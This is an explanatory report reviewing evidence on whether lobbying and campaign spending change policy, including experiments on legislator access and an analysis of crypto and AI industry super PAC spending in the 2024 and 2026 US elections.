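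Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an estimated average of only about 0.05 percentage points. A coalition that spent $3 million without opposition could raise a policy's chance by at most 0.05 points or lower it by at most about 1.2. This gap only weakly supports the idea that blocking is easier, because the margin of error for the 1.2 points includes zero. Kang also found that the gap can disappear under a different formula for how spending affects a policy's chances.

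Lobbying still paid well, because the policies were worth so much. The coal coalition spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth about $802 million to it. The coalition would therefore break even if its lobbying raised the probability of the outcome it wanted by about 0.036 percentage points, or one chance in 2,750. Kang estimated average returns of 137% to 152% for the four coalitions, so the average dollar spent yielded roughly $1.40 to $1.50 in expected value beyond the dollar itself.

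The arithmetic is sound for any policy with high enough stakes, but the finding that lobbying is profitable depends partly on the assumptions in Kang's model. The model assumes that groups lobby only when they expect to gain, and it uses their spending to help estimate what policies are worth to them. If companies often waste money on lobbying, out of habit or because their lobbyists oversell themselves, the model would count some of the waste as profitable spending. Kang could see how much public money was at stake in 27 policies, and the average of $736 million was reassuringly close to the model's estimate of $770 million for policies that directly affected renewable energy, the subject of most of the 27.

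Kang's results cover proposals only once they reach Congress, so they exclude lobbying that helps decide what gets proposed. Kang warns against concluding that a ban on lobbying would leave policy much the same.

### The 22,000% return

The most famous estimate concerns a tax holiday in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. For one year, multinational companies could bring foreign profits back to the United States at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, found that companies saved more than $220 for every dollar they had spent lobbying for the provision, a return of 22,000%. A newspaper account reprinted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009) puts the totals for 93 companies at $283 million in lobbying and more than $62 billion in savings. The drug maker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and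 saved over $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

The 22,000% figure is the return on lobbying only if the provision had no chance without the lobbying and was certain to pass with it. If the $283 million of lobbying instead raised its chance by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $620 million, a return of about 119%, which is close to Kang's estimates. The companies would break even if lobbying raised the chance by about 0.46 points. The 22,000% figure is therefore compatible with lobbying having had very little effect on the provision's chance of passing.

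It is also hard to tell how much of a company's savings to credit to its own lobbying, because a company that had never lobbied could use the same tax rate. Alexander and colleagues found that industry and company size best predicted how much money a company brought home. Large multinationals hold more foreign profit and also tend to lobby more, so lobbying and savings would be correlated even if the lobbying achieved nothing.

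*Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) tries to remove some of this bias with an instrument, a factor that affects how much a company lobbies but should not otherwise affect its tax savings. For the median company, it links an extra $1 million of lobbying to about $32 million in savings, which is about a seventh of the earlier estimate but still very large. The method works only if the instrument has no other connection to tax savings, which researchers can argue for but not prove.

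Both studies examined a lobbying campaign that succeeded. Many companies spend for years lobbying for tax breaks that never pass, and a representative average would include them. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether the return is typical, because it is usually impossible to estimate the direct benefit of lobbying. The tax holiday was unusual because companies disclosed in their own accounts what it was worth to them.

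Share prices can be used to test the value of lobbying without relying on one successful bill. In 2007 Congress tightened lobbying rules and increased the penalties for breaking them. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* reports that, at the time, shares in companies that lobbied did 0.7% worse than expected over three days and 1.4% worse over 21 days. For a company worth $100 billion, a 1.4% shortfall is $1.4 billion, far more than any company spends on lobbying. This suggests that investors thought lobbying was valuable, but other news could have affected these companies during those weeks, and investors may be wrong about what lobbyists achieve.

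### Contacts or expertise

Researchers have also used companies' hiring choices to find out what lobbyists sell. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found that when politicians moved to different committees, lobbyists who knew them tended to follow them to the new subject. A lobbyist who sells expertise in health care should keep working on health care even when a friendly senator moves to a defense committee. The researchers also found some true specialists, whom politicians of both parties listened to, but clients paid extra for connections more consistently than for expertise.

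A senator's departure provides an even cleaner test, because a former aide who now lobbies loses a contact but knows as much about the law as before. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that such lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when their senator left office. *The Market for Political Influence*, a later paper that surveys this research, treats the result as evidence that the premium for former officials depends on their politician staying in office. This suggests that part of what OpenAI pays its former congressional aides for will lose its value when their old bosses leave.

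Still, these studies measure what clients will pay for contacts rather than what the contacts achieve. A client may overvalue access, or want it only to learn early what Congress is planning. Ferguson and colleagues tested several measures of legislators' ties to former staff who had become lobbyists, and none had a statistically significant link with votes to weaken Dodd-Frank. Contacts are also hard to separate from expertise. A senator may rely on a former aide's account of a technical bill because the aide proved reliable over years of working together.

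### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they study different issues. In *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, Baumgartner and Leech (2001) counted the groups that lobbied on 137 randomly chosen issues. The median issue had only 15 groups, while eight issues had more than 300. The busiest 5% of issues accounted for over 45% of the lobbying, and the quietest half for less than 3%. A researcher who studies a famous bill will therefore see hundreds of groups working against each other and may conclude that their spending cancels out, while one who studies a narrow tax provision may find only the companies that want it. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 98-issue study, argue that business can get what it wants when nobody opposes it, or when its opponents can't afford to contest every issue.

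Results also depend on which groups a study includes. Gilens and Page recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and ten industries that lobby heavily on about 2,000 opinion-poll questions, and found that policy tended to follow those groups' preferences. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts this with the weak results of Baumgartner and colleagues, and points to the most powerful lobbies as the explanation. A few organizations with large permanent staffs may have influence that does not show up when researchers average them with hundreds of smaller groups. But Gilens and Page could not rule out that the groups they studied favored policies that were likely to pass for other reasons.

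Most of this research also considers only issues that are already before legislators. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) argue that it therefore overlooks one of the main ways to exert influence, which is to affect which problems Congress addresses. This omission probably makes lobbying look weaker than it is, although nobody knows by how much.

Studying AI bills in Congress would involve several of these difficulties at once. State records are more promising. *CHORUS*, a new dataset, collects the positions that groups took on bills in 17 states. Researchers could use it to check whether AI bills that technology companies opposed failed more often than similar bills on which the companies took no position. Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) describes a proposal to require lobbyists to disclose their positions in New York, one of the states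 where companies and safety advocates have fought hardest over AI.

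## Experiments and interviews on access and persuasion

Researchers can avoid the selection problem in the statistical studies by choosing at random who gets a call, an email or a meeting. If they toss a coin to decide which of 200 legislators a lobbyist briefs, her friends and the legislators who already like the bill will fall about evenly into both groups. Any later difference between the groups must come from the briefing or from chance, and researchers can calculate how big a difference chance is likely to produce.

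No company would choose at random which senators its super PAC supports, so experiments test cheaper interventions, such as one briefing or a few words in an email. Most have taken place in state legislatures, on bills that few voters had heard of.

### Donors and meetings

The best-known experiment on access took place in Congress. In the summer of 2013, the liberal advocacy group CREDO Action sought cosponsors for a House bill to ban a chemical. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with the group to request meetings with 191 House members, all from one party. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, agreed to attend.

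The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three with similar ideology, seniority and environmental records. In each set they picked one office at random and emailed it a request for a meeting with "local campaign donors." The other two got the same email, but with the attendees described as "local constituents." Neither version said which campaigns the attendees had given to. CREDO's staff answered questions from a script to treat all the offices alike.

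| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Describing people as donors made little difference to whether they got a meeting, but it got them meetings with more senior people. For chiefs of staff and for all senior officials combined, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The result for members of Congress is weaker (p = 0.07) because it rests on five meetings in one group and three in the other. With so few meetings, the true advantage could be well above or below the threefold difference in the table.

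The experiment does not show why offices favored donors. Staff may have hoped for future gifts or wanted to discourage gifts to an opponent. They may also have assumed that donors care or know more about an issue. The attendees were mainly small donors, according to a brief from the Scholars Strategy Network. Kalla and Broockman expect large donors to get at least as much special treatment, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

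Two earlier laboratory studies by Michelle Chin and colleagues found that money gave no clear advantage in getting a meeting. According to Magee's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2020), congressional staff filled in a mock schedule for their boss from a pile of meeting requests. They favored constituents, but not people connected to a political action committee. These results are compatible with those of the CREDO experiment, because everyone in that experiment was a constituent and the donors had an advantage on top of that. Staff who know that researchers are watching may also be reluctant to favor donors.

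The CREDO meetings provide little evidence about whether access changes policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups. Several of the nine had never answered the request for a meeting, and the House never voted on the bill.

### Lobbyists and their facts

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested what happens once a lobbyist has a legislator's attention. They ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018 with three lobbyists who had good relationships in their legislatures. Each lobbyist gave technical information about pending measures to legislators the researchers had picked at random.

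In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who volunteered as an advocate briefed members of a southern state's lower house in person. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and discussed four of 16 bills on veterans' affairs with each. The researchers recorded who cosponsored the bills. In the other three experiments, a private college's lobbyist and the president of a colleges' trade association emailed legislators in a northern state about education funding. Individual budget items don't have cosponsors or separate votes, so the researchers counted tweets of support.

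| Lobbyist and year | Support without briefing | Support with briefing | Estimated effect in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| Association president, 2018 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The estimates adjust for each bill's popularity, and the ranges are based on the published standard errors. The ranges rule out large gains but still allow useful ones, since an increase of 2.9 points would give each veterans' bill almost three more cosponsors in a 99-member house. In the last experiment, no legislator in either group tweeted, which provides little evidence about a lobbyist's influence on anything other than tweets. None of these experiments could detect an effect as small as the one Kang estimated for lobbying,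 which on average changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points.

The college lobbyist's experiments also tested less than the title suggests. He emailed every legislator to ask for a tweet but sent his research summary only to the treated group. The results therefore show whether the summary added anything to the request, not whether the request worked. Camp and colleagues fixed this in the last experiment by not contacting the control group.

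In the veterans' experiment, the same information had a different effect when it came from a nonpartisan staffer who worked for the legislature's veterans' caucus. In the separate random group that the staffer informed, 26.7% of decisions were to cosponsor, compared with 16.3% in the control group. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators will act on policy information but are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist.

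The evidence for this is weaker than those percentages suggest. By chance, the staffer's briefings covered two of the most popular bills unusually often. After adjusting for this, the estimated effect falls to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. Zelizer had found an increase of about five points with the same staffer a year earlier, which makes a real effect more likely. But the difference between the staffer and the advocate could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that legislators trusted one more than the other.

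*Social Lobbying* (2022), by Grose, Lopez and colleagues, reports an experiment in which a lobbying firm met some officials outside the office. The legislators it lobbied this way more often publicly supported its client's position. Camp and colleagues put the increase at 12 percentage points, and note that it appeared only when lobbyists took legislative staff to dinner, not when they met them in the capitol. A dinner gives a lobbyist more time and perhaps more goodwill than an emailed fact sheet. It also costs more, so the experiment is some of the most direct evidence that lobbying money can affect a legislator's public position, though it measured public statements rather than votes.

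### Calls from constituents

Experiments with constituents have measured legislators' actual votes. In 2011 a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned their constituents, read out a short description of the bill, and immediately connected willing constituents to the legislator's office.

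Legislators in the groups that got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Getting more calls made no detectable difference. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents about most bills that a handful of calls is enough. But the experiment divided only 148 legislators among four groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the effects of 22 and 65 calls.

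Bergan had run a similar experiment in New Hampshire with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. Its supporters emailed some of the 120 legislators in the study but not others. Magee reports that the emails significantly increased support in two pivotal votes. An average of around three emails per legislator raised support by about 20 percentage points.

These effects are surprisingly large for so little contact, and the true ones are probably smaller. Small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large estimate will stand out from chance. Camp and colleagues add that legislators constantly hear from party leaders, lobbyists, journalists and voters, who cannot all have large, independent effects on the same decision. Bergan expects calls to matter less on well-publicized, partisan issues. Calls and emails may also matter less in Congress. A member of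 the New Hampshire House represents about 3,000 people and a member of the US House more than 700,000, so three emails to a member of Congress are a much weaker sign of what voters want.

Congressional staff say that messages matter in Congress too. In a survey cited in Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence*, 88% said that personalized emails influence the lawmaker they work for, but only about a fifth of that group said the emails had a lot of influence. Staff also have an obvious reason to say that their boss listens to voters.

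The Michigan campaign was also a form of paid lobbying, since the coalition used a consulting firm to find constituents who would call. Money can therefore affect votes by helping legislators hear from voters who already agree with the group. This fits de Figueiredo and Richter's view that politicians most want to know how a position will affect their own careers. They learn little about that from a lobbyist's fact sheet on matching grants, and more from a voter's call. This method also requires willing constituents, whom a company lobbying for an obscure tax provision may not have.

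### Voters in general elections

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own and found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on which candidates voters preferred. Campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and left others alone, and researchers compared the two groups' preferences. The nine new experiments increased the evidence on personal contact, such as door-to-door canvassing, tenfold. The result matters here because legislators would have good reason to fear groups that spend money on campaigns if that money reliably changed votes.

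Campaigns did persuade voters in two rare circumstances. In the first, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. In the second, a campaign contacted voters long before the election and measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded. In a separate brief, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, a canvassing group, ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters from polls and intuition would have.

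Election spending can be useful even if its average persuasive effect is zero, because campaigns also try to get their existing supporters to vote. That finding covers general elections, where most voters already know which party they prefer. In a primary, the candidates share a party and are often little known, so advertising has more potential to persuade voters.

Politicians may also respond to money that would not have changed the election result. House members cannot test how much a super PAC's ads would affect their own race, and losing would end their career, so they might avoid angering the group even if its ads persuade few people. In the CREDO experiment, offices gave donors meetings with more senior people without knowing how much the donors had given or to whom.

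### What insiders describe

Interviews can cover activities that nobody has tested in a randomized experiment. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to study regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. Thirteen interviews were with people in American government, universities, think tanks and similar groups, and four were with experts on the European Union or Britain. None of the interviewees then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

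Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel. Interviewees said that companies warn that regulation would help China win an AI race, and that they present their own voluntary safety policies as a model for the law. A former congressional staffer described companies steering discussions into technical details, where outsiders are at a disadvantage.

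Ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings, dinners and panels, came up in 13 interviews. One researcher said that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Ten interviews covered influence over academics, who often depend on companies for funding and computing power. Nine covered what Wei and colleagues call information management, in which companies publicize good uses of AI while withholding details of their training data, and officials have few other ways to learn about the systems.

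Donations and gifts came up as an important channel of influence in only four interviews, although another interviewee expected them to become one. This finding is probably out of date, since the industry's large gifts to super PACs came later. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, as in the classic theory of capture.

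The counts show in how many interviews a channel came up, not how much it changes policy. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of channels and asked which were most relevant, which may have prompted some of the answers. They did not choose interviewees at random and found some through referrals, so several interviewees may have learned the same stories from one another. Only two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, who are best placed to know why an office changed its position. Even they may not know what the legislator would have done without the lobbying. Company lobbyists might have described their work differently, though they have reasons to overstate or play down their influence.

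### What short experiments can miss

No experiment has followed donors from a better meeting to a changed vote, and a realistic effect would be hard to detect. In the CREDO experiment, the word "donors" raised the chance of meeting a senior official by about 13 percentage points. If each such meeting had a 10% chance of winning a cosponsor, the extra meetings among the 64 offices told about donors would have produced about one more cosponsor, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. There is therefore fairly good evidence that money can secure a hearing but only weak evidence that the hearing changes votes, partly because the experiments are too small to detect such an effect.

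The experiments by Camp and colleagues measured the effect of one more message within an existing relationship. They could not measure the effect of the relationship itself, because the lobbyists already knew people throughout the legislature and any trust they had built was present in both the treated and control groups. Lobbyists might therefore object that the experiments missed the source of their influence, which is years of being useful rather than one briefing. The college lobbyist did contact many of the same legislators two years running, and those who got his research both times were no more supportive. But that result depends on about nine tweets in all, and a few emails and mailings over two years don't amount to much of a relationship.

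These lobbyists gave their briefings after others had written the bills, so the evidence also leaves out earlier lobbying. Hall and Deardorff's theory and Butler and Miller's state data both suggest that lobbying may matter more at that earlier stage, when legislators are drafting bills and setting the agenda. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees made the same point about the period before a draft law exists.

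The experiments also left out some of the legislators who control that agenda. The college lobbyist would not risk being randomly barred from contacting party leaders, so the researchers excluded them. The trade association's experiment excluded leaders of the chambers and of key committees. A better test would randomly choose which newly elected legislators a lobbyist gets to know, then record for several years how the new members vote and which bills they draft, amend and schedule. Few clients would agree to it, because their lobbyist would have to ignore half of the new members, including some who might later chair a committee.

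## Election spending by crypto and AI groups in 2024 and 2026

Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million on the 2026 congressional elections. In the races where money was most likely to matter, most of it backed candidates who lost, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Similar spending had looked far more effective two years earlier. But in both years the groups spent in many races that were never in doubt, so their overall records are weak evidence of the spending's effect.

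### The Fairshake model

Fairshake is a network of three super PACs. The lead committee, also called Fairshake, passes money to Defend American Jobs, which backs Republicans, and Protect Progress, which backs Democrats. Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed, which tracks this spending, lists the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as the main donors. The network also has an affiliated dark money group, the Cedar Innovation Foundation.

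The network builds up a large fund well before an election, then spends heavily against a few critics and uses smaller amounts to support many candidates of both parties who will probably win anyway. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) puts Fairshake's spending on the 2024 elections at $200 million.

Fairshake's ads rarely mention cryptocurrency. Few voters choose a senator for their views on crypto, so the ads use whatever message seems likely to work in that race. Politicians still find out who paid for them. Because the ads were mostly about other subjects, the election results are weak evidence of what voters think about crypto, although after 2024 Fairshake cited a 91% win rate as proof that "the voters last year were clear."

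AI groups have used the same method. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, an AI super PAC spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober, the eventual Republican nominee, a "MAGA warrior." The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad came closest to mentioning AI when it praised Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China."

### Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown in 2024

Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic House member running for an open Senate seat in California. Porter supported strict financial regulation but had taken no real position on crypto, according to *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025). In California's primary, the top two candidates advance regardless of party. Porter came third with about 15% of the vote, while the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Steve Garvey each got about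 32%. The ads would have changed who advanced only if they had driven away more than half of Porter's potential voters, which is hard to believe.

Crypto money could have decided the 2024 Senate race in Ohio. Defend American Jobs spent $40.13 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was a prominent critic of crypto. Brown lost by less than four percentage points, so he would have won if about 2% of voters had switched from Moreno to him. But Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points, and Brown might well have lost even without the crypto spending.

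Fairshake said that Brown was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts." Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as committee chair, told a crypto conference that the industry had put Moreno in the Senate. Both had reason to exaggerate, since Fairshake wanted politicians to take it seriously and Scott was speaking to potential donors.

Fairshake seems to deserve even less credit for some of its other victories. Mueller found that the pro-Israel group AIPAC, its employees or its super PAC had also spent in 61 of the 65 congressional races that Fairshake entered, though some overlap was inevitable because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates. In New York, AIPAC's super PAC began spending against Representative Jamaal Bowman a month before Fairshake did, and spent $9.87 million to Fairshake's $2.08 million. A person with knowledge of Fairshake's internal discussions told Mueller that it joined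 some races for publicity because the result might be "a sure thing." Fairshake denied this and said it chose candidates only for their positions on crypto.

### Recalculating the 92% win rate

After the November 2026 election, a Fairshake spokesman told a crypto newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White separated the races by how competitive they were:

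| Races | Fairshake's side won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 of 92 | 91% |

White's total differs slightly from Fairshake's, perhaps because the two counts treat unfinished races differently. Fairshake backed favorites in 80% of the races, so it could have lost all 18 competitive races and still reported an 80% win rate. If it had won half of them, its rate would have been 90%, close to the rate it advertised.

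Ten wins in 18 races is too weak a record to show whether Fairshake helped its candidates. Coin tosses would pick at least ten winners in 18 two-way races about 41% of the time. A random pick would do worse in a primary with several candidates, so Fairshake may have been better than chance at choosing winners, but that would not show that it changed the results.

The race ratings that Citation Needed uses could also miss the effect of early spending. They come from the Cook Political Report and date from October 20 for Senate races and October 23 for House races, when many ads had already run. If early spending turned a close race into a safe one, this method would count it as safe all along. That is unlikely to explain most of the 74 wins, because Fairshake typically spent little on each.

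White also totaled the money that went to winners and losers. The next table covers all the crypto super PACs but leaves out about $400,000 spent in contests with no result yet.

| Crypto super PAC spending in 2026, $ million | On the winning side | On the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries, favorites | 28.1 | 0 |
| Primaries, competitive races or underdogs | 30.8 | 17.9 |
| General election, favorites | 10.4 | 0 |
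| General election, competitive races or underdogs | 13.5 | 69.5 |

By this measure, just over half of the money backed losers. The results were much better in competitive primaries than in competitive general elections, which fits the experiments finding that campaigns rarely persuade general election voters. Some expensive efforts failed even in primaries. Fortune (2026) reported that Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton and also supported two of her rivals, but she won the Democratic Senate nomination in Illinois. Fairshake spent another $2.5 million opposing La Shawn Ford, a state legislator who had supported regulating AI and crypto, and Ford also won the primary. Both won again in November.

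### Brown's return

The largest loss was in Ohio, where Brown ran for the state's other Senate seat against the Republican Jon Husted. According to Axios' *GOP to crypto*, Brown had softened his position on the industry, and Republicans complained that Fairshake had not yet said whether it would oppose him. In September, Senate Democrats defeated the industry's main bill. Days later, Fairshake confirmed a $30 million campaign against Brown, according to Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026).

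By late October the network had spent more than $55 million in Ohio, far more than in any other race, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending to Beat Sherrod Brown* (2026). White's final figure for the whole crypto industry's spending in the race, which Brown won, is $64 million. Grigera Naón's *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026) gives $40 million "in support," which probably leaves out ads that attacked Brown.

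The crypto industry spent over 50% more in Ohio in 2026 than in 2024 to defeat Brown, who lost the first race and won the second. He might have won by more without that spending. But 2024 was a good year for Republicans and 2026 a very good one for Democrats, and those national swings can explain both results. The money may even have backfired. Before the vote, Davis-Diver (2026) suggested in *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* that technology money could hurt Husted because so many Ohioans were angry about data centers.

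Fairshake lost two of its other three competitive general election races, both for Republican House seats, in Michigan and Wisconsin. It won the third, in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent challenging Senator Pete Ricketts.

### The AI networks

Leading the Future, the largest AI network, launched in August 2025. It is modeled on Fairshake and shares a strategist with it. It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. The network wants a single set of national AI rules that would override stricter state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave $25 million, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the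 2026 Elections*. Other backers include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity.

Leading the Future said it had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its three super PACs had reported only $75.8 million by June. The larger figure includes money raised by affiliated groups, including the dark money nonprofit Build American AI, and may also include pledges that donors had not yet paid.

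Even the money the super PACs report can be hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Public First began as a response to Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress passes adequate federal rules. Former House member Brad Carson leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and former House member Chris Stewart leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. The nonprofit does not disclose its donors, but Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

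Anthropic announced in February that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the company barred the group from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network. Calling the network's super PACs "Anthropic-funded" is therefore too simple, but the restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's public education work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donations on elections.

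The two networks disagree less than their attacks on each other suggest. Both support some rules for AI, including protections for children. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be acceptable as part of a comprehensive federal law, while Leading the Future denied that it opposes all state laws. They mainly disagree about how strong federal rules must be before replacing state ones.

Meta has concentrated on state politics through its own committees, including Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. Another, American Tech Excellence, had $45 million but was dormant when the online tracker recorded it. Meta and Google also jointly fund a super PAC for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future entered state politics too, by funding a PAC that supported Byron Donalds for governor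 of Florida. State legislative candidates usually need far less money than congressional candidates, so the same sum goes further.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle, by White's count. The full amount is higher because this count excludes state races. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that by late June, groups favoring stronger AI rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, more than the $22 million spent by groups favoring lighter ones.

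Both AI networks did well in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two were still awaiting their primaries. Public First had lost only one of 11 races. These records have the same problem as Fairshake's. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win.

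### New York's 12th District

Public First's only loss was in the year's most expensive fight over AI. In October 2025, Alex Bores, a state assembly member and a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its top target. In an early ad, it argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Unlike most of the industry's ads, this one was about AI regulation.

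By February 19, 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores. Public First's Democratic arm then put $450,000 into supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. In an essay a week before the vote, Bores (2026) argued that his victory would show other politicians that they could survive the industry's spending.

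Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had stopped Bores, but Lasher also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

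Published totals for AI-related spending on the race range from less than $10 million to more than $27 million, mainly because they cover different dates and groups. An early version of Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $5.5 million for Bores and $4.2 million against him. Later counts put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at a little over $8 million, but their figures for spending in his favor differ. Stan gives about $15 million for Public First alone, AInauten's *Big tech spent millions on a single US congressional race* gives more than $16 million for all groups favoring regulation, and AIChief, citing Transformer, gives $19.4 million.

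Much of the difference comes from groups outside Public First. For example, the crypto investor Chris Larsen started a super PAC called You Can Push Back that spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both sides covers only the two main networks. It is a little less than the sum of Stan's figures, and no published source explains this remaining gap. Overall, groups spent roughly $8 million against Bores and $15 million to $19 million for him.

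Bores therefore had about twice as much AI money for him as against him. But former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Together with the AI money spent against Bores, that comes to about $18 million, close to the highest estimate of outside support for Bores. His loss is poor evidence that a candidate can lose despite a large financial advantage, because he may not have had one.

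It is also unclear whether the attacks hurt him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that favors AI safety laws, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. He may be right, but the supportive ads also raised Bores' profile, and eight months of campaigning would have helped any little-known candidate. Nobody can separate these effects using one election.

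### South Carolina and the retreat from close races

In July, Leading the Future had $31 million ready for the general election, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It then spent only about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

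Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was becoming. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. If a sponsor is unpopular enough, opponents can cite its ads as evidence that the candidate it supports works for the industry.

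In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate, more than they spent on any other competitive general election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname may have helped, but Democrats did well across the country that night, and Andrews could have won without it.

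Another possible reason for the retreat is that a network that wants allies in both parties takes a risk when it spends on races that could decide control of Congress, because the party it opposes may win and resent it. Spending on safe seats avoids this risk and still earns some goodwill, but it is also the least likely to change who gets elected.

### How the groups explained the results

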